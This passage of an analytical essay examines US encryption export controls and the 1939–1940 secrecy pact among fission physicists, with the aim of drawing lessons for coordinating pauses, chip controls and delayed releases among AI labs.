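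The controls were law, and violators risked prison, so the large companies mostly obeyed while they worked to change the rules. None of this was defection in the repeated-game sense. AI labs would probably respond the same way to a compulsory waiting period that cost them money, and legislators would need to defend it long after passing it.

### What the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but called them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption both abroad and in the United States. They thought the policy had worked for 40 of its 50 years. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), published by GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups that also opposed the controls, called them the "most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption.

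In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications, partly because of the export controls and partly because it was difficult and expensive to build into existing systems. Nobody can say exactly how much sooner it would have spread without the controls, but they kept strong encryption out of the programs that most people used. That mattered more to eavesdroppers than whether a few enthusiasts had PGP. The delay left people who relied on those programs with weaker protection against criminals as well as spies.

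This kind of partial success would be less useful against some AI risks. A spy agency benefits if 99 percent of people use weak encryption, even if it can't read what the other 1 percent send. But if a model can help attack a power grid, keeping it from 99 percent of people may not be enough. Delay is more useful against the risk of labs losing control of their most advanced systems, because only a few companies can build those.

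### Code and chips

A small team of programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption from published research, so the government had no scarce input to control. Training a frontier model, however, takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a government that controls the chips can slow foreign competitors as well as its own companies.

In 1998, Commerce officials expected controls on finished computers to disappear eventually. William Reinsch, who ran the export bureau, noted that fairly powerful chips had been free to export for years. "The secret here is the chips, not the box," he said, according to EE Times' *Vienna agreement loosens some exports, but sets limit on products*. American controls now cover advanced chips, though smuggling and foreign data centers weaken them.

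Encryption was also easier to match than frontier AI because it only had to be good enough. A foreign 128-bit product gave most customers all the protection they would ever want, and it cost little more to make or run than a weak one. AI has so far had no such stopping point, and each more capable model has generally cost more to train. By the time a foreign lab matches today's best American model, it may therefore still be behind.

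Chip controls can delay the first foreign model with a dangerous ability, but they can do little to contain an open-weight model after its release, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

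## The secrecy pact among fission physicists, 1939 to 1940

Unlike the American software companies that had to obey the encryption rules, the physicists who studied nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940 had no such rules, and at first the American government declined to make any. They still tried to get rival laboratories to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. An attempt in the spring of 1939 collapsed within weeks. Another, in 1940, lasted through the war, even though physicists could not be fined for breaking it.

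### What Szilard wanted to keep secret

Around the start of 1939, physicists learned of fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, after a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

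Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy. According to Leo Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not a remote possibility if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

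On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but made no firm request. He promised to cable if American physicists decided to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, and did not mention secrecy.

No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were trying to get the same result, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. If either laboratory had known how few competitors it had, the two could have kept the secret for a while by agreeing not to publish.

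### The laboratories that agreed to wait

By then the Columbia physicists had also found the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then urged Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

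When news of the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought continued silence would persuade Joliot-Curie to cooperate, since the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones. Withholding results was the only penalty Szilard could impose, and it was weak because the Paris group could make the same measurements.

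While Columbia deliberated, Szilard and his friends went on recruiting. On March 31 the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to a friend in Joliot-Curie's group. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

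Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support and expected British journals to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which was also studying neutrons from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. The plan still needed the agreement of the physicists in Paris.

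### Why Paris published

Around April 5 the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that an American news agency, Science Service, had already publicized the Carnegie group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, and that the Carnegie physicists had promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered that he favored publishing now. On April 7 his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5.

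Weart collected the reasons that members of the Paris group later recalled for not joining the pact. Joliot-Curie believed in open, international science. The group also feared that whoever published first would get the credit, and that without it they might not find money to develop nuclear power. A second Science Service report had already wrongly described their March discovery as confirming American work. They could also hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They might have trusted it more if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

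They also doubted that secrecy would achieve much. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, and they expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

Joliot-Curie gave Szilard a narrower explanation on April 19. He wrote that his only reason for refusing was that journals and newspapers were already discussing the energy that fission could release. He accepted the principle of a pact, but thought it had to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. The later recollections are probably more complete, since a scientist writing to a competitor has little reason to admit that he wants the credit.

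Joliot-Curie had promised nothing, so he was strictly an outsider rather than a defector, but his decision ended the restraint just as a defection would have. The members could not punish him, and if they had kept waiting, they would only have lost credit to him. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared on April 15.

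Pegram also acted on a false alarm. Rabi had learned that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. Pegram did not know how many laboratories had joined the pact, so he took Goldhaber's knowledge as proof that it had failed rather than a sign that it was spreading.

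The French estimate, published on April 22, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the War Office and the education ministry, and official research began in Germany and Britain. Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous. Success might have achieved less than he suggests, because the March article had already told German physicists that fission releases neutrons, and they could have counted the neutrons themselves. Still, a delay of a few months could have been valuable, since war was only five months away.

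### Holding papers back through the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would organize secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, and asked the journal not to print it yet. With Albert Einstein's help, he let the White House know that the paper would appear unless the government took some action. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

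Szilard saw that silence was harder on young physicists, who had not yet built reputations. He suggested using a special fund to supplement their salaries in return for not publishing. The government committee remained almost inactive, and the physicists eventually relied on a cheaper form of compensation.

In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed that the academy's research council oversee publication. The council set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit led its group on uranium. Editors sent him any paper they were unsure about, and he circulated it to the other members before telling the editor whether to print it.

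Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Physicists who kept quiet would therefore still get credit for their discoveries, though later. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview by Weart (1975), Breit recalled that some colleagues were skeptical at first. He named the group after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and left Szilard out because of prejudice against him.

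The system came slightly too late to stop one important paper. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard an article predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold the article. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, in Berkeley, who had carried out the first step of the process Turner described.

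McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission, and they broke no promise by publishing it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the episode helped win support for Breit's plan. It also showed why authors could not be the only judges of their own papers, since only someone who had read Turner's paper could see the danger. Within a few weeks, Breit's group controlled what American physicists published on fission.

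### Why the second attempt held

Protecting credit cannot fully explain Breit's success, because Weisskopf's cable had offered Joliot-Curie much the same thing in 1939. Breit also had the backing of the National Academy, which the refugees had lacked, and the cooperation of the editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, so it was hard to break the pact without his noticing. Some cartels gained similar control by selling all their output through a joint agency.

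The war also made the pact easier to keep. Foreign rivals had stopped publishing, so an American who waited was less likely to lose credit for a discovery to physicists in Paris. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Smyth adds that so many physicists soon moved into war work that the committee had almost no papers left to review. The pact therefore faced a serious test only briefly, although this was before the United States entered the war.

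The physicists still received credit for the work they withheld. In January 1941 McMillan, Glenn Seaborg and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* evidence of what they suspected was plutonium, and a second letter in March confirmed it. The journal held both until 1946. The first letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), appeared with its 1941 date and a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld". It was among 18 letters and articles that Tate prepared to release that spring, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

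Unlike a fine, which makes defection less attractive, this kind of compensation makes withholding more attractive. In the earlier two-lab example, adding 4 to the profit from withholding in every period lowers the required discount factor to 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a single expected fine of 4. But members have to believe they will receive the compensation. In 1945 Smyth could only hope that the authors would be able to publish at least some of their work.

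AI labs would be harder to compensate than physicists, because a physicist can still enjoy the credit for a discovery five years later, but a lab can't recover five years of lost sales. An independent evaluator could record when a lab first reached a capability, so that the lab could later prove it had been ahead. That might help with recruitment and reputation, but someone would still have to replace the lost revenue by paying the lab to wait, as Szilard wanted to pay young physicists.

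### What German physicists missed

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but agreed when Pegram then made the same request.

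German physicists did their own experiments later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their result, though they would still have had to build a reactor and then a bomb.

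The secrecy also affected friendly scientists. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 brought their preference for deuterium with them, and the British also came to regard carbon as an unlikely moderator. The 1939 plan might have prevented this, because it would have sent American manuscripts to British laboratories.

### What the silence revealed

Breit could disguise his group's name, but readers of American journals could still see that papers were missing. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

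In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to urge Stalin to start building one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Igor Golovin, a Soviet scientist quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, said the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

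Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's letter. Soviet spies reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and their reports increased the Kremlin's interest, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The absence of fission papers in the journals supported these reports.

Open publication had helped the Soviet Union too. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941), the physicist argued for military research on atomic energy, relying on recent papers mostly published abroad. Secrecy could keep a figure like the one for carbon from a foreign laboratory, but once physicists knew that a bomb might be possible, a sudden stop in publication suggested that someone was trying to build one.

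If several American AI labs stopped releasing models at the same time, Chinese officials would similarly have to guess why. They might conclude that the labs were being cautious, or they might suspect that the labs were racing in secret and tell Chinese labs to speed up. A pause meant to slow a rival down would therefore need inspectors the rival trusts.
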